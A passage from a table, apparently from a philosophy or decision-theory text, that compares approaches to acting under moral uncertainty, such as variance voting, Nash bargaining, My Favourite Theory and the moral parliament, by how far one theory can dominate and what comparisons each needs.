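| Maximin | Can give it control | Only to the lowest values | No | Levels |
| Equal range within each choice | None from scale, but a theory with only two levels can dominate | Relative, and none with two options | Yes | None |
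| Narrow variance voting | None from scale, but an outlier on a large menu can dominate | Relative, and none with two options | Yes | None |
| Broad variance voting | None from scale, but very unusual options can give it control | Relative | No | None, but every conceivable option needs a weight |
| Variance averaged over a learning agent's states | None from scale, but a rarely relevant theory can dominate when it applies | Relative | Yes | None |
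| Nash voting | None from scale, because each theory has a fixed budget | Relative, if theories can save votes | Not in the experiment | None |
| Trimmed mean | Limited if its credence is below the cut-off | Reduced | No | Units and levels |
| Highest median | Limited if its credence is below half | Very little | No | Levels |
| Bounded utility | Grows up to the ceiling | Weak near the ceiling | No | Units and levels |
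| Ignoring tiny credences | None below the threshold, unlimited above it | Full above the threshold | No | Units |
| Excluding theories known to be false | Unlimited unless she knows the theory is false | Full for the remaining theories | No | Units |
| My Favourite Theory | None, but dividing its rivals can make it the favourite | None | No | None |
| My Favourite Option | None | None | Yes | None |
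| Nash bargaining | None from scale, but the disagreement point can favour it | Relative | Yes, if it moves the disagreement point | None |
| Moral marketplace | None from scale, since its share of resources equals its credence | Relative, through trade | Yes, if it moves the disagreement point | None |
| Moral parliament | None from scale | Relative, through trade | Yes | None |
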